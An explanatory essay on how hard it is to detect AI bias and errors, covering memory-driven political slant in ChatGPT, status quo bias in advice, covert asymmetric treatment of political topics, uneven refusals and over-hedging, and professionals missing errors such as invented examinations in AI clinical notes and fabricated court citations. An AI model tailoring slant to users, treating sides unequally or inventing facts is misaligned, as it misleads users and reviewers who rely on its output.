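If people tend to miss slant that favours them, slant that adapts to each reader would be the hardest to notice. Assistants now have the means to adapt in this way. ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on earlier conversations, and a user's complaints about gun laws or questions about union dues give some indication of their politics.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect on real accounts just before the 2026 US midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The participants stated their politics in a survey that ChatGPT never saw. A browser extension then sent the same questions through each person's account, each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates'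 positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

The researchers asked each question twice in each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, and they needed to measure how much answers differ when memory plays no part. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models were not told whether memory had been on.

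With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own side by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale by the researchers' own conversion. If the scores follow a bell curve, a Democrat's answer with memory on would favour the Democrats more than one with memory off about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and think the shift comes from what the answers emphasise.

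The Princeton researchers also report that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", but their figure shows only that memory changes the slant, not that the answers end up further from neutral. The difference in slant between an answer with memory on and one with memory off was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers with memory off. If ChatGPT's usual answers lean left, a small shift towards the user's politics would bring them closer to neutral for a Republican and take them further from it for a Democrat.

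The true effect could be larger or smaller. Switching memory off does not make a user anonymous, since a model can often still access the user's name and rough location, so the comparison may miss some of the personalisation. The judges are language models, and Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans. The researchers call their analysis preliminary. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* also cites Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who is studying voters' use of AI in a separate project. He and his colleagues thought it was too early for firm conclusions about chatbot bias, though he advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

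A smaller study shows what such a change of emphasis can look like. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts for an invented Republican and an invented Democrat. They gave ChatGPT each person's views on abortion, gun rights, diversity programmes and vaccination, but never named a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democrat. The study used so few accounts, and its comparison was so largely qualitative, that we can't infer from it how large the shift is for ordinary users. The invented users' views were also probably more consistently partisan than those in most people's chat histories.

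The shift can be very large when people state their opinions outright. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. Changing a voter's policy positions changed the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details changed them by 0.5 to 7. Most of the shift from policy positions is appropriate, because a voter who lists her positions and asks which party suits her wants the answer to depend on them. Whether the models matched left-wing voters to the right party is a separate question. By contrast, the Princeton participants had not asked ChatGPT to take their politics into account when it explained the effect of tariffs.

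No reader could notice a shift as small as the one at Princeton from a single answer. Asking again with memory off wouldn't reveal it either, because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway.

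## Slant that shows only across many answers

A chatbot that argues against the death penalty in one answer is not necessarily biased. The argument may be a good one, and the chatbot might argue the other way if asked again. If it takes the left-wing side of question after question, most people would call it biased, even though each answer would still be defensible. A single user would struggle to notice this, because they see few answers and have nothing to compare them with.

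### How little one answer shows

Suppose that every political answer favours either the left or the right. A balanced chatbot favours the left in 50% of its answers, and a slanted one in 55%. A user thinks they are equally likely to have either chatbot. The slanted chatbot is 1.1 times as likely as the balanced one to give a left-leaning answer (0.55 ÷ 0.50), so by Bayes' rule, one such answer raises the probability that the chatbot is slanted from 50% to 52.4%. The slanted chatbot is only 0.9 times as likely to give a right-leaning answer, so if the next answer leans right, the probability falls to just under 50%.

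Even 100 answers aren't enough to show with confidence whether a chatbot is slanted. If 55 of them lean left, the average for the slanted chatbot, the odds that it is slanted become 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how many answers a reliable test needs:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of a balanced chatbot's answers that lean left, and p₁ is the same share for a slanted one. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly calling a balanced chatbot slanted to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a slanted one. If p₀ is 50% and p₁ is 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.957 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is 783.

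| Left-leaning answers from the slanted chatbot | One such answer multiplies the odds by | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 783 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 194 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 47 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 20 |

Someone who asks one political question a week would need 15 years to collect 783 answers, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. The answers also have to be independent, because a reader can't learn much about how a chatbot treats tariffs from ten answers about abortion.

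The formula also assumes that the user judges every answer correctly. If they misjudge one answer in five at random, a 55% lean looks like 53%, and the number of answers needed rises to about 2,180. But people tend to miss slant that favours their own side, so a left-wing user would undercount the left-leaning answers however many they collected.

Users form opinions from far fewer answers. If a million people each asked a perfectly balanced chatbot five political questions, about 31,000 of them, or one in 32, would get five left-leaning answers, and another 31,000 would get five right-leaning answers. People in both groups could post screenshots that convincingly make the chatbot look biased.

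Even a long chat history would not give the user a proper comparison. Comparing the share of left-leaning answers with 50% assumes that a fair chatbot would side with the left on half of this user's questions, but the fair share might be 40% or 65%, depending on what the user asks. The user needs to know how the chatbot would have answered the same questions with the sides reversed, and they never asked those.

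### How paired prompts supply the comparison

Researchers can ask both questions. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo did so in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how they tested for it in advice on policy:

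1. They wrote the same dilemma in two versions. In one, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would cost 1% of the emissions the turbines save. In the other, the pause is already policy, and the staffer asks whether to repeal it.
2. They varied everything else equally in both versions. Four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings gave 24 scenarios, and each ran with every whole percentage from 1 to 100 as the size of the trade-off. With two versions of each, that made 4,800 prompts.
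3. They sent all the prompts to six chatbots and got 28,800 answers.
4. A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.
5. They compared the two versions. The chatbots recommended going ahead with a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

In the wind-turbine pair, a chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it. Either answer is reasonable on its own, since birds and emissions both matter, and a staffer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot would also advise against the opposite change. Asking another chatbot probably wouldn't help, because differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers. The lean toward existing policy appeared whether that policy helped or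 harmed the climate, according to Anthropocene's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026), so a preference about climate policy can't explain it.

Anthropocene also describes the chatbots as 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping existing policies. That overstates the effect, because 7.5 is a ratio of odds. The chatbots supported existing policies only about twice as often as new ones, 70% versus 34% on average. Those averages give odds of 2.33 (0.70 ÷ 0.30) and 0.52 (0.34 ÷ 0.66), a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is probably larger because it compares answers within the same scenarios and chatbots, which tends to give a higher figure than pooled percentages do.

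A user could try this by rewording a question and asking again, but one pair of answers would prove little. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) notes that running the same prompt again may change the answer. Researchers therefore have to run each version more than once, as the Princeton team did when testing ChatGPT's memory, and compare how often each gets a certain kind of answer. To tell 70% from 34% as reliably as in the table above, a user would need about 30 answers to each version. A user could collect that many, but would first have to suspect this particular bias.

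Paired prompts can still leave the cause of a difference unclear. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas and also leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question. A chatbot that said "no" to both "Should we introduce this policy?" and "Should we repeal it?" would seem to favour the status quo, even if it was only leaning towards "no". Asking "Should we keep this policy?" would separate the two explanations, because a chatbot with a status quo bias would say "yes".

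Another way to avoid the problem is to offer two options, label one of them the status quo, and then swap the label. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) used this design and counted it as status quo bias if a model chose whichever option had the label. A model that favors one option regardless of the label will choose it both times.

Some preference for existing policies is also sensible, because repealing a policy takes work and its adoption is weak evidence in its favour. A fair adviser might therefore show a small gap between the two versions, but these reasons seem too weak to justify a gap of 36 percentage points.

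People who took a test like this themselves would probably see through it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports a similar experiment on how models divide a budget, and notes that human participants who saw every framing would likely realise what the researchers were varying. Similarly, a chatbot user who saw both answers about the turbines side by side should easily notice the contradiction.

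### Matched requests about the left and the right

Testing for political slant requires looser pairs of questions, because changing only a label can't turn a question about the left into one about the right. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked language models to explain how good, bad, right and wrong each subject is. With five wordings for each of these four requests, that gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

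Researchers looked for what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 received the same critical request about Christianity and about Islam. For Christianity, it listed harms ranging from colonialism to sexual shame. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead critiqued particular laws, movements and practices. Many readers would find either answer reasonable, and only someone who sees both can notice the difference in treatment.

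Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that can produce such differences, in seven categories:

| Category | What may differ between the sides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | Which facts and cases the answer includes | One side's successes and the other's failures |
| Framing and emphasis | Space, order and labels | "Inheritance tax" or "death tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | Word choice | One side "stated" and the other "claimed" |
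| Agency and causality | Who gets the credit or blame | "Mistakes were made", or the name of whoever made them |
| Sourcing and authority | Whose views appear, and with what description | A "respected analyst" or a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Whether the answer engages with criticism | Pointing to a similar fault in the critics |
| Epistemic double standards | How much proof each side has to provide | Calling only the unwelcome conclusions complex |

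Most of these are ordinary features of writing. Every author has to choose an order and verbs, so a single "claimed" isn't evidence of slant. It becomes evidence when the model keeps using "claimed" for one side and "stated" for the other.

Another language model, again GPT-5.5, scored the answers in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, it rated each pair of answers as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias in how they treated the two subjects. For Helpfulness Consistency, it scored each answer separately on doing what the user had asked, with specific evidence and without much hedging or moralising. Higher percentages are better on both.

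| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

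Phan and colleagues use two scores because a high score on either one alone can be misleading. A model that hedges about everything treats both sides alike but isn't helpful. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to this, scoring 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that argues strongly for whatever position the user requests is helpful, but it may use different tricks for each side.

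The names of the scores are a little misleading. Helpfulness Consistency averages how helpful the answers are and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, as would one that gave half-hearted help to both. Claude's 64.3% therefore doesn't show that it helps one side more. Sentiment Consistency does compare the sides, but it counts a difference in either direction. A model that favoured the left in half of the pairs and the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Only the latter would have a systematic slant, so the score needs another figure that gives the direction.

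The results also depend on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for sentiment when asked to "argue" that a subject was good or bad, and 18.0% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was. The choice of judge matters less, but GPT-5.5's sentiment score ranged from 26.8% to 41.7% across four language-model judges. Small differences in the middle of the table therefore mean little. Qwen3-14B after training had the best average score with all four judges.

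Phan and colleagues write that covert bias is often hard for users to detect in a single answer. That is likely, given how the bias works, but they report no test on people, and language models did all the scoring. Phan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 935 voters, in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. This is evidence that the conversations influenced voters, but it doesn't show whether the voters noticed a slant. The claim would be fairly easy to test directly by giving some people one answer from each pair and other people both.

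### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The last two rows of the table show the effect of Political Consistency Training, the method Phan and colleagues propose. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and about 1,000 prompts. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and gradually adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher.

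Half of the prompts asked Qwen to judge how good or bad a position or person was, and the score depended on how helpful the answer was. The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge then placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing one) to 5 (like the right-wing one). An answer in the middle earned 4 points, an answer one step away earned 2, and an answer at either end earned 1. The researchers multiplied these points by 3 if the answer reached a real conclusion, by 1 if it hedged, and by 0 if it had almost no content.

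Multiplying the scores prevents an answer from doing well by saying little, which is the easiest way to look neutral. A balanced answer gets 12 points if it reaches a real conclusion, 4 if it takes no position, and 0 if it has no content. A substantive answer with a moderate slant gets 6, more than the balanced answer that takes no position.

Training raised both consistency scores by more than 40 percentage points, but the sentiment score was still only 61.5% because the judge continued to find asymmetry. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well with this kind of judge, since the training judge and the final judge used the same list of techniques. But the model also improved from 82% to 98% on a test Anthropic designed, with different requests and scoring rules.

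A bigger uncertainty is the definition of "balanced" as the midpoint between two texts that a language model wrote. If one of those texts is milder than the other, the trained model will learn a slant and the judge will reward it as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked several models for this problem and chose Gemini partly because of the results. GPT-5.5 was less suitable because more than half of its left-wing and right-wing answers were almost indistinguishable.

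Instructions alone had less effect. Anthropic publishes on its website the text that tells Claude how to handle politics, which includes an instruction to end one-sided pieces with opposing views. When the researchers added this text, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Whether the lower helpfulness score is a failure depends on what a user wants, because the helpfulness judge counts lengthy opposing views as hedging, while a reader trying to make up their mind may well want them.

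### Three tests with different verdicts

The disagreement about opposing views helps explain why tests of the same models can reach very different conclusions.

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. According to Phan and colleagues, its evaluation scores single answers for five kinds of bias. It can catch an answer that is one-sided or emotive in itself, but it is less suited to catching a pair like the criticisms of Christianity and Islam, in which each answer might pass on its own.

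Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation, also from 2025, pairs tasks from one side of a political dispute with matching tasks from the other. The model does well if it helps with both, or declines both when the request is unacceptable. It counts as biased if it helps one side more readily. The evaluation scores the model's treatment of opposing views separately.

Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that The Washington Post asked six models questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey of how Americans rate AI answers. The Post requested answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. An answer counted as slanted if it gave only one side.

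Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's evaluation on several of the models the Post tested. The shares for the Post's test come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Gave only the left's side (the Post) | Even-handedness (Anthropic's evaluation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Opus | 43% (version 4.8) | 90% (version 4.7) |
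| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 looks very biased in one column and quite fair in the other, and both results can be right because the tests measure different behaviour. A model may write an equally good essay for either side on request and still take the left's side when asked what should happen. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 favoured overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending. Ordinary users probably ask what should happen more often than they request an essay for each side, so the Post's result matters more to them, while a conservative student who needs help with a speech has more reason to care about Anthropic's evaluation.

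Grok 4.3 shows the reverse. *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an account of the test on the conservative site The Western Journal, reports that 33% of Grok's answers leaned right. The Post's percentages fit a list of 30 questions, so Grok apparently gave 12 left-leaning answers, 10 right-leaning ones and 8 that gave both sides. Grok's answers as a whole were the most evenly split between left and right, but most people who asked it one question would have heard only one side. Gemini gave both sides in nearly every answer, yet a test that compared only the left and right totals would have ranked Grok as more balanced.

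The Post's finding that Grok leans left is accurate for the questions tested but is weak evidence of how it would answer others. If Grok had picked sides by tossing a coin, 12 or more of its 22 one-sided answers would have leaned left about 42% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-leaning answers and one right-leaning one, and a coin would produce a split that far to the left less than once in a million tries. The Post also asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, which makes the result for each question more reliable but doesn't add any new questions.

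Schaul reports that Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers and OpenAI could not reproduce the Post's findings about its model. One possible reason is that the Post used the models through the developers' interface with its own instructions, so people who use the apps may get different answers. Anthropic said that Claude usually has more space to add context. The thirty-word limit could turn a slight preference into a one-sided answer, but Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit.

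Other tests define bias by the opinions a chatbot will endorse. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. A chatbot can score near the centre on such a quiz and still frame its answers in a one-sided way. So if a company reports low bias and a newspaper reports high bias, both may be right because they measured different things.

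### When equal treatment is unfair

All these tests reward some kind of symmetry, and symmetry is a fault when one side has much better evidence. The model the Post found most balanced was also the only one to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, namely that it could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that a chatbot that accommodated them would be playing down facts or rights.

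The pairs in Phan and colleagues' test raise the same problem. One pair is veganism and the carnivore diet, and one request asks for evidence that each is good. If researchers have studied one diet far more thoroughly than the other, an honest answer about it will be more confident, and a judge that looks for "asymmetric skepticism" may mark the difference as bias. The list of techniques also includes false balance, so the judge has to decide in each case whether a difference in treatment is a bias or corrects one.

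Some evidence suggests that this conflict is real. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by Fulay and colleagues that training models to be truthful can itself make them lean left, and conclude that developers need to correct the lean afterwards. A critic could conclude instead that the test for balance marks models down for being right. The finding alone doesn't establish either conclusion, since training on true statements might also teach a model the style or politics of whoever collected them.

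Defenders of symmetry reply that most political questions are not like this. Andrew Hall told Schaul that people take the facts and then "add your values on top of them". A model that always supplies the left's values on a question such as the death penalty is therefore doing more than following the evidence. Phan and colleagues left purely scientific disputes out of their training topics, and they argue that their method affects only questions that left and right contest.

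Another reply is that fairness requires applying the same standards, not reaching the same verdicts. Phan and colleagues point out that someone who says "I hate cats" isn't biased against cats in particular if they dislike all animals equally. By this standard, a model may be more critical of one diet than the other if it demanded the same quality of evidence for both. This is a good answer in principle, but a judge that sees only the two finished texts can't easily tell whether a harsher tone comes from a harsher standard or from worse evidence.

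The wind-turbine test largely avoids this problem, because the birds and the emissions are the same in both versions. Christianity and Islam have different histories, as do Obama and Reagan, so some differences between the answers are legitimate, and nobody knows how many. Researchers could get closer to the turbine design by inventing a study of a gun law. They could keep the methods and the number of participants the same and change only whether the study found that the law reduced or increased deaths. If a model's answers described the study as rigorous in one version and flawed in the other, the evidence would not justify the difference.

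## When professionals review AI drafts

Organisations that use AI for serious work mostly rely on a professional to read each draft before it goes out, rather than comparing hundreds of answers as a research team would. A doctor signs the clinical note, a lawyer signs the brief, and an editor approves the article. These people know far more about their subjects than the crowdworkers in earlier experiments, and checking is part of their job. But they still miss a lot, as professional reviewers did long before AI wrote any of the drafts.

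### What peer reviewers missed before AI

Peer reviewers are researchers who check a paper for a journal before publication. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The team had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

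Some reviewers then had face-to-face training, some worked through a package on their own, and a control group had neither. The overall average rose only to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the medical evidence, gives 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones, apparently from the same trial, and rates the certainty as low. According to ReimagineReview, an online registry of peer-review projects, the gain was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to complain. Every test paper was faulty, so the trial has no false-alarm rate that could show whether this happened.

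The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious flaw is a good reason to reject a paper, but reviewers who already dislike a paper may also look harder for flaws.

Published papers contain many errors that nobody planted. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an automated checker over published papers on AI, then examined by hand the errors it flagged in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263 errors and judged 86 of them substantive, about 1.4 per paper. Reviewers may have spotted some that the authors never fixed. Still, a reviewer who misses an error in an AI draft isn't necessarily doing worse than reviewers usually do.

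### How a finished draft changes the task

AI drafts may also introduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In medicine, *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received drugs they did not need.

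*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a clearer experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
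|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but the most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong ones. A hospital that looked at its doctors' results with a reliable system would therefore learn little about which of them would catch the system's errors. The figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

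A language model's draft includes the full written answer as well as a suggested category. A doctor answering a patient from scratch has to work out from the patient's message what the symptoms could mean and how urgent they are, while a doctor reviewing a draft starts with an answer and looks for something wrong with it. If the draft leaves out a dangerous possibility, nothing in it will remind the doctor to consider it.

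*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafts. A lawyer can check a misquoted case against the record. To find a controlling case that the draft left out, the lawyer has to redo the research that the tool was supposed to save. The argument is slightly too strong, since an expert may notice at once that a famous case is missing. But it identifies a real conflict, because the more of the original thinking a reviewer repeats, the less time the draft saves. (Programs that review papers have trouble with omissions too. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, all seven that no system found were omissions.)

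### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to handle 18 such messages. The doctors could edit each AI draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

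Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Because this average is so close to 65%, the minimum miss rate for each error, the doctors must have missed all four at similar rates. This is a little surprising, because the misspelling and the vaccine advice were visible in the drafts, while a doctor could find the other two errors only by going back to the patient's symptoms. But the experiment included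 only one or two errors of each kind, too few to show that omissions are no harder to catch.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since about two-thirds missed the error, roughly a quarter must have edited the draft but left the error in. In hospitals that monitor these systems by measuring how much of each draft doctors change, a doctor who adds a friendlier greeting but misses the child's symptoms will look like a careful reviewer.

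In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, which would fit the research on rare targets in visual search.

The experiment included only 20 doctors, so the 65% miss rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The patients were invented, so mistakes had no consequences. Neither summary mentions a comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Such a group is needed to show how much the AI draft contributed, because doctors in a hurry might overlook some cases of ketoacidosis even when writing their own replies.

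Doctors also seem choosier in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in the drafts for 1,570 messages. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 in those they had discarded.

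Clinicians may have recognised and discarded the worse drafts. They may also have used drafts mainly for simple questions, on which the model makes fewer mistakes. A few kinds of error were more common in the drafts they used, including failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care. Reviewers overlooking omissions could explain this, but the difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts, so it could easily be chance.

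### Doctors and wrong advice on diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Everyone could also use ordinary reference material, and consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

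Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

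These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the drop in those cases was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

The researchers conclude that the wrong advice caused automation bias. It probably did, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. In the three altered cases, the control group received good advice while the other group received advice with planted errors. A doctor who noticed every error and ignored the advice would have had to rely on their own judgement, and could still have scored lower than a colleague who was given a good answer. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

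*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of blood disorders, gives some reason to take this objection seriously. A model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. Some of what looks like harm from bad advice may be the absence of the help that good advice would have given.

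In the Pakistani trial, AI errors still influenced doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it. It also measured whether the errors influenced the doctors rather than whether the doctors noticed them.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which a clinician then signs. *From authoring to editing* argues that this signature is a safeguard only if clinicians are good at reviewing notes and actually review them. It finds that published research addresses neither condition, since most studies of scribes measure time saved and the burden on doctors.

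The scribes do make errors for reviewers to find. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial products produced from the same 142 consultations. Two AI models, told to reject every complaint they reasonably could, confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), whose lead author works for the AI evaluation company Composo, reports that two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, where no such examination was possible.

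The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained one. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing model raised the share of complaints it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The notes were also unedited software drafts. A doctor who has just finished a phone appointment knows she didn't examine the patient, and would catch the invented examination if she read that line.

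*Ambient AI in primary care* reports on 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of notes. Nearly all notes needed correcting according to 41%, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers don't show how many errors the doctors miss, because doctors can report only the errors they have noticed.

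Human review can work well on some errors. *For the record*, a review of this technology, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Misheard words often leave odd sentences, but an invented examination reads like a real one, so it is hard to spot, as errors in fluent text generally are. The same review warns that omissions in AI notes may be particularly hard to identify.

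### Invented cases in court

Outside experiments, nobody knows how many errors there were to find, but records of failures can still show who found them. Courts keep the best records. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The list grew from 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October, according to the legal software company Vaquill, or by about five a day. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives 2,203 for what appears to be the same list, with 1,264 from 2026.

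More use of AI and more searching by courts could each explain part of this growth. Better models have not ended the problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which judges are less likely to know from memory and so have to look up.

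In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. They had checked one ChatGPT output against another. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often catch the fake cases. The only real case cited in one Texas lawyer's brief was one the other side had supplied. Judges sometimes catch the fakes too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the court itself noticed at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases and ten that misrepresented the law. One of the judges asked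 the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them.

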